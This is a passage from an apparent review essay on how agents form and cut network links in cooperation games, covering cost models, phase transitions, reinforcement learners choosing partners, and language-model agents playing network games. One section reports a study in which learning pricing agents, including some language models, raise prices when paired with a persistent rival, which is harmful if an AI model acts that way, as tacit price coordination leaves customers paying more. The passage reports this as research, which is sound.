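Agents who give 40 percent can keep one partner at λ = 0.3, two at 1.1 and five at 3.0. These limits match the pairs, chains and connected network in the simulations, without any agent needing more partners. Snellman and colleagues thought that a typical run of the dictator model starts with every agent linked to every other, and that agents then cut links until few enough remain for the living cost.

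Snellman and his co-authors interpret λ as outside pressure that makes individuals depend on one another. But an agent that only wanted more money would ignore a living cost when choosing partners, because it pays the same amount with or without a given link, so the cost cancels out of Jackson and Wolinsky's conditions for a stable network. A model of dependence would need agents that look for partners when they run short, or drop out when they have nothing left.

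### What happens when agents forget

The 2018 dictator-game model has a second parameter, the speed at which agents forget. Each round, every account moves towards zero by up to a fixed amount, so agents who have separated can eventually link again.

With no living cost and no forgetting, the population consisted of pairs and short chains. Chains had at most four members among 100 agents and up to nine among 300. Linked agents gave away everything. Snellman and colleagues thought this was most likely because agents without a living cost had no reason to tolerate unfairness. Raising the living cost with no forgetting produced sharp peaks in path length and susceptibility at λ = 2. Raising the speed of forgetting with no living cost produced smaller peaks when accounts moved by 1 unit a round.

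Snellman and colleagues concluded that forgetting affected the network more than the living cost did, while the living cost had more effect on how much agents gave. Without a living cost, the average number of partners almost equalled the speed of forgetting. When agents forgot at 2.5 units a round or more, raising the living cost still added links, but the networks were already well connected, so there was no sudden change. The sharp move from chains to a network therefore depends on agents who never forgive, and Snellman, Barrio and Kaski's later model has no forgetting.

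When both parameters were large, the network had two parts. In one, which Snellman and colleagues called trade associations, all agents were linked to one another and gave similar shares. In the other, generous agents had many stingier partners, who had few other links and almost none to one another. Triangles were rare in this part, probably because a partner's gifts to a shared neighbour reduce the lead an agent gets from its own gift.

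Snellman and colleagues also looked for settings that produced realistic giving. With λ = 7.5 and forgetting at 2 units a round, agents gave about 25 percent on average and about 12 percent of them gave more than half, compared with 28 percent and 12 percent in the meta-analysis of dictator games described in the opening section. Because they chose the settings to match these figures, the agreement is not a test of the model. The match weakened in larger populations, and with 400 agents the average gift fell slightly below 20 percent.

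Inequality generally rose with the living cost and fell as agents forgot faster. In a run with λ = 5 and no forgetting, the poorest agent stayed at zero and the richest had about four times the average. In a run with fast forgetting and no living cost, all agents had similar wealth. (Snellman and colleagues' text gives the Gini coefficients as about 0 for the first run and 0.6 for the second, but by their own description of the wealth it must be the other way round.)

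### Is it a phase transition?

Snellman, Barrio and Kaski call the change a phase transition and compare it to a liquid freezing. In physics, the term strictly means an abrupt change in a large system at a critical value that gets sharper as the system gets larger.

Snellman, Barrio and Kaski's main evidence is that the peaks grew taller as the number of agents rose from 50 to 1,000. This should happen if separate chains join into one component containing a fixed share of the population, a well-known transition in random networks. The evidence is good for the pure ultimatum game, where both peaks are sharp and fall in the same place. In the other games, the peaks and the average degree give values of λ for the change that differ by around 15 percent. Only ten runs with 500 agents and five with 1,000 support the trend, and they say they would have needed longer runs to get accurate results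 near the change. Some of the growth in path length is also automatic, since a chain of 200 agents is twice as long as a chain of 100.

I think the term is justified for the joining of chains but unproven for the precise critical values, especially in the dictator game. A stricter test would check whether the three measures converge on one value of λ as the population grows.

### Dividing effort freely

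Do, Rudolf and Gross found a similar change in a model with neither status nor a living cost. In Do, Rudolf and Gross (2009), in *Patterns of cooperation*, agents do not choose between cooperating and defecting. Each divides its effort freely among all the others, as researchers divide their time among joint projects. If e_ij is the effort that agent i puts into its link with j, agent i earns

P_i = Σ B(e_ij + e_ji) − C(Σ e_ij).

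Both partners receive the full benefit B of a link, which is an S-shaped function of their combined effort, so small efforts achieve little and large ones bring diminishing returns. The cost C depends on an agent's total effort and rises faster than that effort. Agents continuously shift their effort in whichever direction raises their payoff most, and most possible links end up receiving no effort.

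In the networks that remain, agents connected by reciprocated links all invest the same total, although none can observe the others' totals. Extra effort on a link brings both partners the same return, and each adds effort until that return equals the cost of a little more effort. That cost is therefore the same for both partners, and because it rises with total effort, their totals must be equal too. The same argument applies to each link in turn.

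Agents that make the same total effort can receive different payoffs. In a chain of three, each end agent puts all its effort into one link, while the middle agent splits the same amount between two. The middle agent therefore contributes a third of the effort on each link but receives two benefits. Even so, links were more evenly distributed than in a random network with the same average degree.

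If every agent invests E in total and every link receives σ, the average degree is 2E/σ. Two agents form an isolated pair when their link takes all their effort, while long chains need links that take little more than one agent's effort. In Do and colleagues' simulations, large components appeared once the average degree reached about 1.91. With at most 100 agents in the simulations, they considered it debatable whether this counted as a phase transition, a more cautious view than that of Snellman, Barrio and Kaski.

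A link lasts only if agents put more than a minimum amount of effort into it. If the cost of effort rises and agents put in less overall, they can keep fewer links, and connected networks break into chains and pairs.

In some links, one agent invested and the other gave nothing. At some average degrees, these one-sided links made up as many as half of all links. Do, Rudolf and Gross (2012), in *Coordination, Differentiation and Fairness in a Population of Cooperating Agents*, then lowered the cost of effort for agents with high benefits. Well-connected agents contributed more to each link, and one-sided links disappeared from the simulations. But the lower cost also led these agents to form more links, so payoffs became less equal.

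### Three costs compared

A link cost also limits how many partners agents keep by ruling out links that add too little value. In *Equilibria, Efficiency, and Inequality in Network Formation for Hiring and Opportunity* (2024), people pass job opportunities on to their contacts, and each link must raise a person's chance of getting an opportunity by more than the link costs. With any positive cost, the number of contacts per person stays below a fixed limit however large the population is, but there is no such limit when links are free. Nearly everyone also ends up linked only to people whose number of contacts differs from their own by at most one.

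A link cost can affect behaviour even when agents cannot change their links. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, simulated 5,000 players who copied more successful neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. Every player paid κ for each of its links.

κ made no difference when all players had eight neighbours, because it lowered everybody's payoff by the same amount, but it mattered a great deal when a few players had very many neighbours. A cooperator with k neighbours, a share p of whom cooperate, earns k(p − κ). If κ is smaller than p, well-connected cooperators are the richest players and others copy them. If κ is larger, each additional neighbour lowers a cooperator's payoff. With p = 0.5 and κ = 0.6, a cooperator with 40 neighbours loses 4 a round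 and one with two neighbours loses 0.2, so the well-connected player copies the other.

Unequal networks lost much of their advantage for cooperation once κ passed about 0.24, and all of it at κ = 1. When κ was above about 2, players with few neighbours hardly ever changed their behaviour, and the share of cooperators stayed near its starting level of one half for thousands of generations.

*Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) reports that cooperation can fall abruptly as κ rises. On a network of 10,000 players with an average of four neighbours each and T = 1.1, nearly everyone cooperated until κ reached about 0.58, and just above that value cooperation fell to a much lower level. Very close to 0.58, the population switched back and forth between the two levels, because players occasionally changed their behaviour at random and a change by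 one very well-connected player could be enough to cause a switch.

The fall in cooperation was sharp at every population size, but it was not a textbook phase transition. In a magnet at low temperature, the time spent in one state before switching to the other grows with the size of the system, so an infinitely large magnet would stay in one state forever. Here that time did not grow with the population, so an infinite population would not have two lasting states.

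Players in Masuda's model cannot cut links to avoid the cost. When κ is greater than 1, even a link between two cooperators gives both a net loss. Players who could cut their links would do so, and Masuda expects that everyone would end up alone at high enough costs. At moderate costs, being able to cut links can reverse the effect of cost on cooperation. In Hanaki and colleagues' model, cooperation was higher when links cost more, because the cost kept players from gaining too many partners.

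| Cost | Agents can change their links | Fixed network, equal numbers of links | Fixed network, unequal numbers of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living cost λ | More links among status-seekers, no effect on agents who only want money | No effect | No effect |
| Link cost κ | Usually fewer links | No effect | Less cooperation, sometimes abruptly |

The entries for fixed networks assume that players compare payoffs when deciding whom to copy. A living cost lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it cancels out of those comparisons.

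### Four forms of network

In all of these models, a cost changes how many links agents have. In *Strategic Origins of Network Structure*, Riedl and Smead (2026) instead studied where the links go. Each agent has a fixed type, such as cooperator or defector, and decides how to divide its outgoing links among the types. A partner cannot refuse a link.

U_XY is what an agent of type X earns from a partner of type Y. (In Riedl and Smead's Methods, a, c, b and d stand for U_XX, U_XY, U_YX and U_YY, so their b and c are not the benefit and cost of the donation game.) Agents start by linking at random. The model adds the same constant to all payoffs to make them positive. In each round, an agent then multiplies the share of its links going to each type by the payoff from that type and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

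Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, in a population that is half cooperators and half defectors. A cooperator earns 2 from a cooperator and −1 from a defector, and a defector earns 3 and 0. Adding 2 gives 4 and 1 for cooperators and 5 and 2 for defectors. The share of links that go to cooperators then changes as follows:

| Round | Cooperators' links | Defectors' links |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
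| 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |

Eventually, cooperators link only to one another and defectors link only to cooperators, which forms a core-periphery network with the cooperators as its core.

Riedl and Smead call the end point a game-graph equilibrium. It is a state in which no agent could earn more by pointing a link at a different type. A Nash equilibrium asks whether anyone would gain by changing behaviour, while this concept holds behaviour fixed and asks whether anyone would gain by changing partners. With two types, only two comparisons matter, and they produce exactly four networks:

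| Type X earns more from | Type Y earns more from | Network |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Two separate groups |
| Y | X | Each type links only to the other |
| X | X | X is the core, Y the periphery |
| Y | Y | Y is the core, X the periphery |

The proof uses the fact that each type has one best partner type, unless two payoffs are equal, and that agents move their links towards it. Two types allow four combinations of best partners, and three types allow 27, including a cycle in which X links to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Riedl and Smead proved that the result holds for any process in which links to the best type never decrease and keep growing while there is room to improve. The proportions of the types in the population don't affect the result.

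A prisoner's dilemma always produces the third network in the table, with cooperators as type X, because everyone earns more from a cooperator than from a defector. Neither a living cost nor a link cost changes this. Each agent has a fixed amount of linking to distribute, so either cost lowers the payoffs of all its options equally and leaves their order the same. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether a population splits into pairs or chains.

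### When partners can refuse

The defectors stay at the edge of the core only because cooperators can't get rid of them. A cooperator who receives a link from a defector loses 1 by helping it, but the model leaves out this loss when it updates the cooperator's own links. If links need the consent of both sides, or if either side can cut them, the cooperator refuses or cuts the link. Cooperators then link only to cooperators, and defectors can link only to one another. In the donation game defectors earn nothing from each other, so linking makes no difference to them. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a small link cost, they form a second group.

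The same reasoning applies whenever everyone wants the same partners. In Stallen and colleagues' experiment, where both people had to choose each other, top types mostly paired with one another. If partners had been unable to refuse, top types would have become the core. Bara and colleagues' rule, under which one of the two agents decides, falls between these two cases.

Consent can also separate people who compare themselves with their friends. In *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (2022), friendships bring benefits, but a friend who consumes more is a burden. People who value links more, relative to what consumption costs them, consume more. Those who value links less refuse to befriend these heavier consumers, and the population divides into separate social classes. People for whom the comparisons outweigh the benefits of friendship have no links.

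### Reading payoffs from real networks

The same core-periphery network, with type X as the core, can come from a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a hawk-dove game or a game with no conflict. Riedl and Smead tried to tell these games apart by inferring from real networks the payoffs that would have produced them.

One of their examples is world trade from 1994 to 2024, in which they found a core and a periphery. Their forecasts of trade patterns a year ahead had 98.7 percent less error than a forecast of random mixing, and 4.8 percent less than a forecast that the existing tendency to trade with similar countries would persist. The forecasts also used the sizes of the core and the periphery in the year being predicted.

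Riedl and Smead's conclusion that the core exploits the periphery is weaker still. In 2010, about 22 percent of countries were in the core (type X) and the rest were in the periphery (type Y). Riedl and Smead set the payoffs U_XX at 2/3 and U_YY at 1/3 by convention, and estimated U_YX at 0.73 and U_XY at 0.22. They describe the 0.73 as what the core earns from the periphery, but by the definitions in their Methods, it is what a peripheral country earns from a core country. The estimates would then imply that peripheral countries gain more from the core than core countries gain from one another.

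Neither reading can be confirmed from the network, because it determines only how much each type prefers one partner to the other (the ratios of U_XX to U_XY and of U_YY to U_YX), not how one type's payoffs compare with the other's. If the convention had been 0.9 and 0.1, the same trade data would have given a U_YX of 0.22 and a U_XY of 0.30, with the same fit. Core countries would then earn more than peripheral countries from either kind of partner, and the game would no longer be a dilemma.

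## Reinforcement learners that choose partners, 2013 to 2026

The agents in Riedl and Smead's model move their links towards the partners who give them the highest payoffs, but they never change how they behave. Since 2013, physicists and computer scientists have built models in which agents learn both how to behave and whom to play with. These agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a payoff after each one, and become more likely to repeat those with high payoffs. The visitors in Skyrms and Pemantle's earlier model learned whom to visit in roughly this way.

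A reinforcement learner learns only from its own payoffs, so cooperation cannot spread as it did in most of the earlier models, where agents copied richer neighbours. A learner that tried cooperating, as the leader's imitators did in Zimmermann and colleagues' model, would earn less and go back to defecting. Cooperation can last among such learners only if it raises the cooperator's own payoff, for instance by keeping or attracting partners who help.

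Most of these studies use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and moves that estimate a small step towards what it earns. If its estimate for cooperating is 2, it receives 3 and its learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.1. In the full method, the agent also counts what it expects to earn afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking at random.

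The other common method, policy gradient, adjusts the agent's probabilities directly. If the agent cooperated and then earned more than a reference level, such as its usual earnings, its probability of cooperating rises a little, and if it earned less, that probability falls. On average, these adjustments are in the direction that raises the agent's expected earnings, given how everyone else behaves at the time.

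### Stars, and how exploration dissolves them

In *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2013), each agent divides its attention among the others. An agent earns the payoff of the game with each partner, multiplied by the share of attention that partner gives it. Each agent has the same probability of cooperating with every partner.

Without exploration, an evenly connected network breaks up. Suppose any two of three defectors, A, B and C, earn 2 each when they play each other. If all three split their attention equally, each partner is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. If B happens to give A 60 percent of its attention, B is worth 1.2 to A while C is still worth 1. A therefore gives B more attention, which makes A worth more to B, and the two keep shifting their attention towards each other.

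In simulations with more agents, the networks that lasted consisted of stars, and small stars were more common than large ones. Suppose four outer agents give all their attention to a centre that divides its own equally among them. The centre earns 2 and each outer agent earns 0.5. An outer agent cannot earn more by shifting its attention elsewhere, because no other agent gives it any.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every agent in these networks that had a partner defected. Each agent in this model compares the payoffs from cooperating and defecting while treating its partners' attention as fixed, and defecting always earns more. It ignores the possibility that a partner will later turn away, so partner choice shapes the network without helping cooperation.

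Star networks disappear when agents explore enough. Kianercy and Galstyan found a critical exploration rate above which an evenly connected network is stable. Random visits also removed the stars in Skyrms and Pemantle's model, but the agents mostly ended up in pairs.

### From exploiting cooperators to joining them

Learners that can see how others have behaved can discover that behaviour affects who plays with them. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave 20 agents this information in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each round, every agent sees everyone's last action and picks another agent, who cannot refuse to play. The payoffs are 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent has two small neural networks, one for picking partners and one for playing,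 and both learn only from game payoffs.

Training ran in episodes of a fixed number of rounds. Agents paired at random learned to defect and never stopped, while agents that could choose their partners went through four phases.

| Episodes (approximate) | What most agents learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | To defect, before they have learned to pick partners well | Mutual defection |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick agents who have just cooperated, and defect on them | Exploitation |
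| 5,000 to 15,000 | To defect on partners who have just defected and cooperate with the rest | Exploitation falls, and mutual cooperation overtakes it at about 10,000 |
| After 15,000 | Tit for Tat | Mostly mutual cooperation |

Exploitation is a necessary step towards cooperation. Agents first learn to recognise cooperators because exploiting them is profitable. Cooperators then play more games than anyone else, including some with other cooperators, in which they earn 3. The payoffs help because being picked never lowers a cooperator's total. It earns 0 when a defector picks it, the same as if nobody had. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it would lose 1 each time a defector picked it.

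Fewer agents pick a partner that has just punished a defector, because they see only its last action. A Tit for Tat player that has just defected on a defector looks like a defector itself. Agents that always cooperate avoid this problem but still benefit when others punish defectors. They earned the most in the third phase, when inequality was greatest. If all agents copied them, nobody would be left to punish defectors, the same weakness that made the cooperative populations of Graser and colleagues collapse.

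Agents that explored more went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end, while agents that explored too little failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### Exclusion grows out of cooperation

The agents in that study learned to choose partners and to cooperate at the same time, so it is hard to tell which led to the other. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two using the simplest possible network, two agents joined by one link. The agents play for ten rounds. Either can cut the link, but both must agree to restore it. They earn nothing while it is cut. Otherwise, they play a game that pays 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent has one neural network that controls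 the link and another that controls cooperation, so the researchers could fix one and let the other learn.

When both agents learned everything from scratch, they did not learn to cooperate, even if they could change the link in every round. When one agent always cooperated, its partner exploited it if the link was permanent or could change only every second round. If the link could change in every round, cooperation developed, declined after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered. When one agent played Tit for Tat, cooperation emerged even if neither agent could cut the link.

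Ueshima and colleagues also fixed one agent's link rule so that the agent connected to cooperators and disconnected from defectors. This rule is close to out-for-tat, but it was not enough to start cooperation. They conclude that agents learn exclusion after they learn cooperation, and that exclusion then strengthens the existing cooperation.

The payoffs help to explain this order. A defector earns 2 or 0 from the link and would get 0 without it, so it gains nothing by cutting. A Tit for Tat player loses 1 to a defector, then defects too and earns 0 from the link. Only an agent that always cooperates keeps losing 1 a round while linked to a defector. Most agents therefore do at least as well by staying connected, and unconditional cooperators have the strongest reason to learn to exclude defectors. With only two agents, though, a cooperator that cuts the link has no other partner to turn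 to, so leaving is less attractive than in a larger population.

### Learning when to leave

Agents in a larger population still learn to cooperate when their only choice about partners is whether to leave. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated 20 Q-learners playing 20-round episodes with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, either partner can end the pair, and the simulation randomly re-pairs everyone who is available. Agents see their partner's last action, even when the partner is new.

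In the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect. Over the next 2,500, some learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, while others learned to stay with everybody. These two rules were dominant by episode 20,000, and cooperation overtook defection only then. Nearly 80 percent of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and the share levelled off at about 85 percent.

Agents learned out-for-tat first because it is the easier rule. Staying with a cooperator benefits an agent whether or not it cooperates itself, and leaving a defector carries no penalty here. Once enough agents follow the rule, cooperators find each other and stay together, so cooperating becomes worthwhile too. By the end of training, about 20 percent of agents still changed partner in each round, and defectors made most of the decisions to leave. When the researchers imposed out-for-tat on all agents, more than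 80 percent again cooperated, but they reached that level sooner, so having to learn the rule delayed cooperation without reducing it much.

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed agents' knowledge of a new partner's last action. The agents have separate policies for the first round with a new partner and for all later rounds. Nearly all of them learned to defect in the first round. Most then stayed with their partners and cooperated from the second round, either always or by Tit for Tat, with many leaving partners who defected. Cooperation reached about 75 percent after five million episodes. The agents had learned the trust-building phase that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derived in theory.

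According to the theory of restarts, one opening defection is too few for these payoffs, and the minimum is two. If every new partner cooperates in the second round, an agent that defects in both of the first two rounds and then leaves earns 1 + 5 every two rounds, or 60 in a 20-round episode. An honest agent that stays with its first partner earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58. But a cheat earns only 2 in two rounds when its partner is also a cheat. Allowing for the time an honest agent loses with bad partners, cheating earns more than honesty only if more than about 94 percent of new partners cooperate in the second round. These populations were well below that level, so the remaining defectors reduced the payoff from cheating and helped to protect the cooperators.

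When Russell and colleagues also gave the agents a separate policy for the second round, most learned to defect in the first two rounds, the theoretical minimum, and cooperate from the third. However, only about 60 percent of games ended in mutual cooperation after ten million episodes. The extra round of defection explains little of the fall, since it is one round in twenty for a pair that stays together. They attribute the rest to learning, because with more possible strategies and frequent changes of partner, agents find it harder to tell a lasting good relationship from one that exposes them to exploitation.

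Early in training, many agents used the reverse of out-for-tat after the first round. They left partners who had cooperated and stayed with partners who had defected. An agent that had just defected on a cooperator would therefore leave, which amounts to hit-and-run.

### How different the agents have to be

For agents that learn by policy gradient, we can calculate when leaving a partner makes cooperation worthwhile. In a large population playing the donation game, each agent cooperates with its own probability y, and these probabilities have mean m and variance v. Agents play two rounds. Everyone follows out-for-tat, so a pair stays together only if both cooperated in the first round. Otherwise, each gets a new partner at random from the whole population.

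1. Cooperating in the first round costs an agent c.
2. If the agent defects in the first round, its partner leaves. The next partner helps it with probability m on average.
3. If the agent cooperates, a partner of type y cooperates too with probability y, stays, and helps again with probability y. With probability 1 − y the partner defects, and the agent leaves and meets someone who helps with probability m. The agent's average chance of help in the second round is therefore the average of y² + (1 − y)m.
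4. The average of y² is m² + v, so this chance equals m² + v + m − m² = m + v.
5. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the expected help in the second round by bv.
6. Cooperating in the second round costs c and brings nothing, because no round follows.

The agent has a single probability of cooperating for both rounds, so a learning step adds up the two comparisons: bv − c in the first round and −c in the second. On average, agents become more cooperative only if

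b × v > 2c.

The variance matters because out-for-tat keeps partners who have just cooperated. If agents differ in their probability of cooperating, such a partner is more likely than a stranger to cooperate again. If they don't, keeping the partner has no benefit.

Suppose half of the agents cooperate 10 percent of the time and half 90 percent. Then m is 0.5 and v is 0.16. An agent has a 66 percent chance of help in the second round after cooperating, compared with 50 percent after defecting. With b = 15c, this gain is worth 2.4c, which exceeds 2c, so cooperation rises. With b = 10c, it is worth 1.6c and cooperation falls. The variance v cannot exceed 0.25, its value when half of the agents always cooperate and half never do. Even then, b would have to be above 8c, so cooperation could never rise in the running example, where b = 3 and c = 1.

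The condition is this strict because the game is short and because agents draw new partners at random from the whole population. With three rounds, the same population would need b above 8.9c for its least cooperative agents to become more cooperative, and above 6.5c for its most cooperative ones. If new partners came from a pool of recently separated agents, as in the model of Graser and colleagues, losing a partner would be worse for an agent. In the two-round example, the average agent in the pool would cooperate 39 percent of the time, and b above 9.4c would be enough.

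The reverse of out-for-tat, in which pairs stay together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds. An agent who cooperates gets a new partner, who helps with probability m. An agent who defects keeps its partner if the partner defected too. Such partners are less likely than average to help, so the defector's chance of help falls to m − v. The advantage of cooperating is again v, but it comes from punishing defectors by keeping them together rather than from rewarding cooperators by keeping them together, as out-for-tat does.

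In longer games, out-for-tat gives the strongest push to agents who already cooperate often, because they are the most likely to keep a good partner for several rounds, while the reverse rule most strongly pushes those who mostly defect. Rules that ignore the partner's behaviour give no such push, because an agent's choice then doesn't affect who its next partner is. Defection took over in simulations of two such rules, always staying and always leaving.

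Learning also changes the variance it depends on. Each step is proportional to y(1 − y), so agents who almost always cooperate or almost always defect hardly change. In simulations of 1,000 agents with b = 3 and c = 0.1, both out-for-tat and its reverse divided the population into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. The condition requires a variance of 0.067 for these payoffs, but the agents started with only 0.05. Random differences in payoffs added the rest by pushing agents with similar probabilities apart. Even a population in which everyone starts at one half can produce a group of cooperators if the learning rate is high enough. With a low rate, agents follow the average closely and learn to defect.

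McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin reach a similar conclusion about selfish learners that follow a gradient in repeated games. Two such learners typically miss the best outcome if they always play each other, but they can reach it if they learn from brief encounters in a large population and are flexible in their choice of partners.

### Sparse networks and known opponents

In all of these models except the first, any agent can meet any other. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) put 32 Q-learners on fixed networks, where each agent played randomly chosen neighbours and saw their last action. The study generated 100 networks of each of three kinds. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 5c, shifted and rescaled to 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3.

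Agents with many neighbours learned to defect. In random networks where each pair of agents had more than a 20 percent chance of being linked, most populations ended in complete mutual defection. At 20 percent, an agent has about six neighbours. Networks with an average distance of less than 2.5 links between agents nearly always ended with mutual defection in more than 80 percent of games. Where the average distance was more than 3 or 3.5 links, depending on the kind of network, mutual defection stayed below about 60 percent.

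Sparse networks have longer paths, so the effects of sparsity and path length are hard to separate. Starting with a regular pattern of four links per agent and moving some links at random partly separates them, because this shortens the paths without adding links. Mutual defection still rose as more links moved. But moving links at random also breaks up closed triangles, so the increase could come from lower clustering instead of shorter paths.

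Small neighbourhoods probably help because agents meet the same few partners repeatedly. A neighbour's last action was then often towards the agent itself, so the neighbour learns something when the agent defects in return. Fan, Leung and Turrini, in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, add that a cooperator surrounded by many defectors loses more than one in a pair. They address this by having agents learn their links along with their behaviour.

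Son and colleagues then let agents pick their partners from the whole population, as Anastassacos and colleagues had. Agents generally came to cooperate with each other in about half of all games, even though a cooperator lost points whenever a defector picked it. Showing agents an opponent's last five or ten actions instead of one made no significant difference. But when agents saw an opponent's identity along with only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent. Defectors could now learn which individuals always cooperated and exploit them, while avoiding those who retaliated. When agents saw five or ten past actions, adding identity did not significantly reduce cooperation.

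In the experiments with people, cooperation fell when players could not tell which neighbour had defected. The learners in this study already had that information because they saw each opponent's last action before playing. Knowing each opponent's identity also let them treat individuals differently regardless of that last action, and defectors gained the most from this.

### Learning whether to move a link

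In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) had agents learn when to rewire their links. The agents have four links on average, though a few have very many, and each learns separately how to treat each neighbour. At regular intervals, an agent that cooperated while a neighbour defected can move that link to another agent. It learns whether to do so from its total earnings from that neighbour since the last opportunity.

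When waits between opportunities were short, cooperators quickly formed clusters. With long waits, agents gathered more evidence about each neighbour and cooperation improved gradually. Intermediate waits could suppress cooperation, and the result then depended heavily on how tempting defection was.

These agents learn when to leave, but they follow a set rule for where to go. Agents that mostly cooperate look for other cooperators, and agents that mostly defect look for other defectors. Perc and Szolnoki warned that cooperation is bound to spread under rules like this, so these results are weak evidence that learning produces the clusters.

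Weng and Lee also compared Q-learning with a simpler method in which an agent becomes more or less likely to break a link depending on whether its latest earnings from that link were satisfactory. Q-learning produced more cooperation, particularly at intermediate waits, which they attribute to its ability to value a relationship over time. However, the simpler learners made random decisions 20 percent of the time and the Q-learners 2 percent. Random rewiring breaks up good partnerships, so this difference may explain some of the gap.

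### Sellers that keep the same rival

Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the players of a prisoner's dilemma, but the game does not model how their cooperation affects anyone else. Two competing sellers face a similar dilemma. Both earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether it matters if learning sellers keep meeting the same rival. Four agents traded in 16 markets with two sellers each, over 8,000 rounds. The agents set prices using a table of Q-values, and each also had a small language model that could send messages in some runs. In half of the 40 runs, each agent had the same rival throughout. In the other half, the computer re-paired the agents at random every 50 rounds on average.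 The researchers also varied whether sellers could see each other's prices.

Arslan and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0, what sellers earn when each makes its best reply to the other, to 1, what a single owner of both firms would earn. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 0.27 (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. Keeping the same rival also raised settled prices by 17 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The team preregistered the profit test but added the price analysis afterwards.

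Having one permanent rival seemed to matter more than having long relationships in general. In further runs with plain Q-learners, a single permanent rival raised profits by 0.23, while about three permanent rivals raised them by only 0.05, an increase that could be due to chance.

The threat of retaliation against a price cut, economists' usual explanation when rival firms meet repeatedly, can't explain all of this result. When sellers could not see their rival's price, the Q-table that set prices could not respond to a cut, yet the prices they settled on rose as much as they did across all runs. The increase in profits also lasted to the end of training, whereas it shrank over time when prices were visible. A regulator looking only for punishment would have missed the higher prices in the runs with hidden prices.

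Arslan and colleagues suggest that the two sellers' estimates become coupled. When one seller tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, so it raises its estimate of that price. If the two keep meeting, their estimates can rise together without either seller reacting to the other. Only about half of the predictions the researchers derived from this idea held up, so the mechanism remains uncertain.

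These sellers could not choose or drop a rival, because the computer paired them, as an online marketplace might. An operator that pairs sellers could therefore keep prices down by re-pairing them, but this is not possible where, for example, location determines who competes with whom. The experiment also shows that lasting partnerships, which help cooperation in most of the models and experiments with partner choice, can make outsiders worse off. Language models that set prices without training for the task gave mixed results. Two Qwen2.5 models priced higher with a lasting rival when their instructions left out the rival's price, but priced inconsistently when the instructions included it. Models from two other families priced high whether or not the rival changed.

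## Language-model agents that form and cut links, 2024 to 2026

In other experiments since 2024, researchers have let language models pick their own partners, whereas a computer picked the models' rivals in Arslan and colleagues' pricing experiment. The researchers describe the rules in ordinary words, tell the model what the other players have done, and ask it to choose its links. Unlike the agents in the last section, such a model does not learn from its payoffs. Its answers depend on its earlier training and the text it is given, so the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the payoffs.

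### Eight agents and sixteen rounds

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, used eight agents to run a small version of the human experiments in which participants could change partners. Each agent started with $1.00 and played 16 two-stage rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be.

1. Every agent learned its budget, who its neighbours were and what they had done in the previous round. It then cooperated, which cost it 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, or defected. An agent that could not afford to cooperate had to defect.
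2. The program picked one of the agent's neighbours, or an agent it had no link with. Knowing what that agent had last done, the model answered "keep" or "remove" in the first case and "add" or "skip" in the second.

The players were four small, free models called Mistral, Llama3, Gemma3 and Phi3. Some groups used one model for all eight agents, and mixed groups had two agents of each. The game began on one of three networks: a ring of close neighbours with some links moved at random, a network with a few well-connected hubs, or one that linked each pair with a 30 percent chance. These are the shares of decisions in which agents cooperated:

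| Model | Mixed, ring | Mixed, hubs | Mixed, random | Alone, ring | Alone, hubs | Alone, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3 | 97% | 97% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma3 | 44% | 53% | 81% | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi3 | 28% | 31% | 37% | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on random networks to the broader contact they allow, but density explains it equally well. In the mixed groups of eight, where an agent can have at most seven links, agents began with an average of 6.25 links on the ring, 3.5 on the network with hubs and 2.5 on the random one. Overall cooperation rose as the number of links fell, from 66 to 70 to 76 percent. An agent with six neighbours pays 30 cents to cooperate and can do so only three times if nobody helps it, while an agent with two neighbours can do so ten times.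 Some agents on the ring may therefore have defected because they could no longer afford to cooperate.

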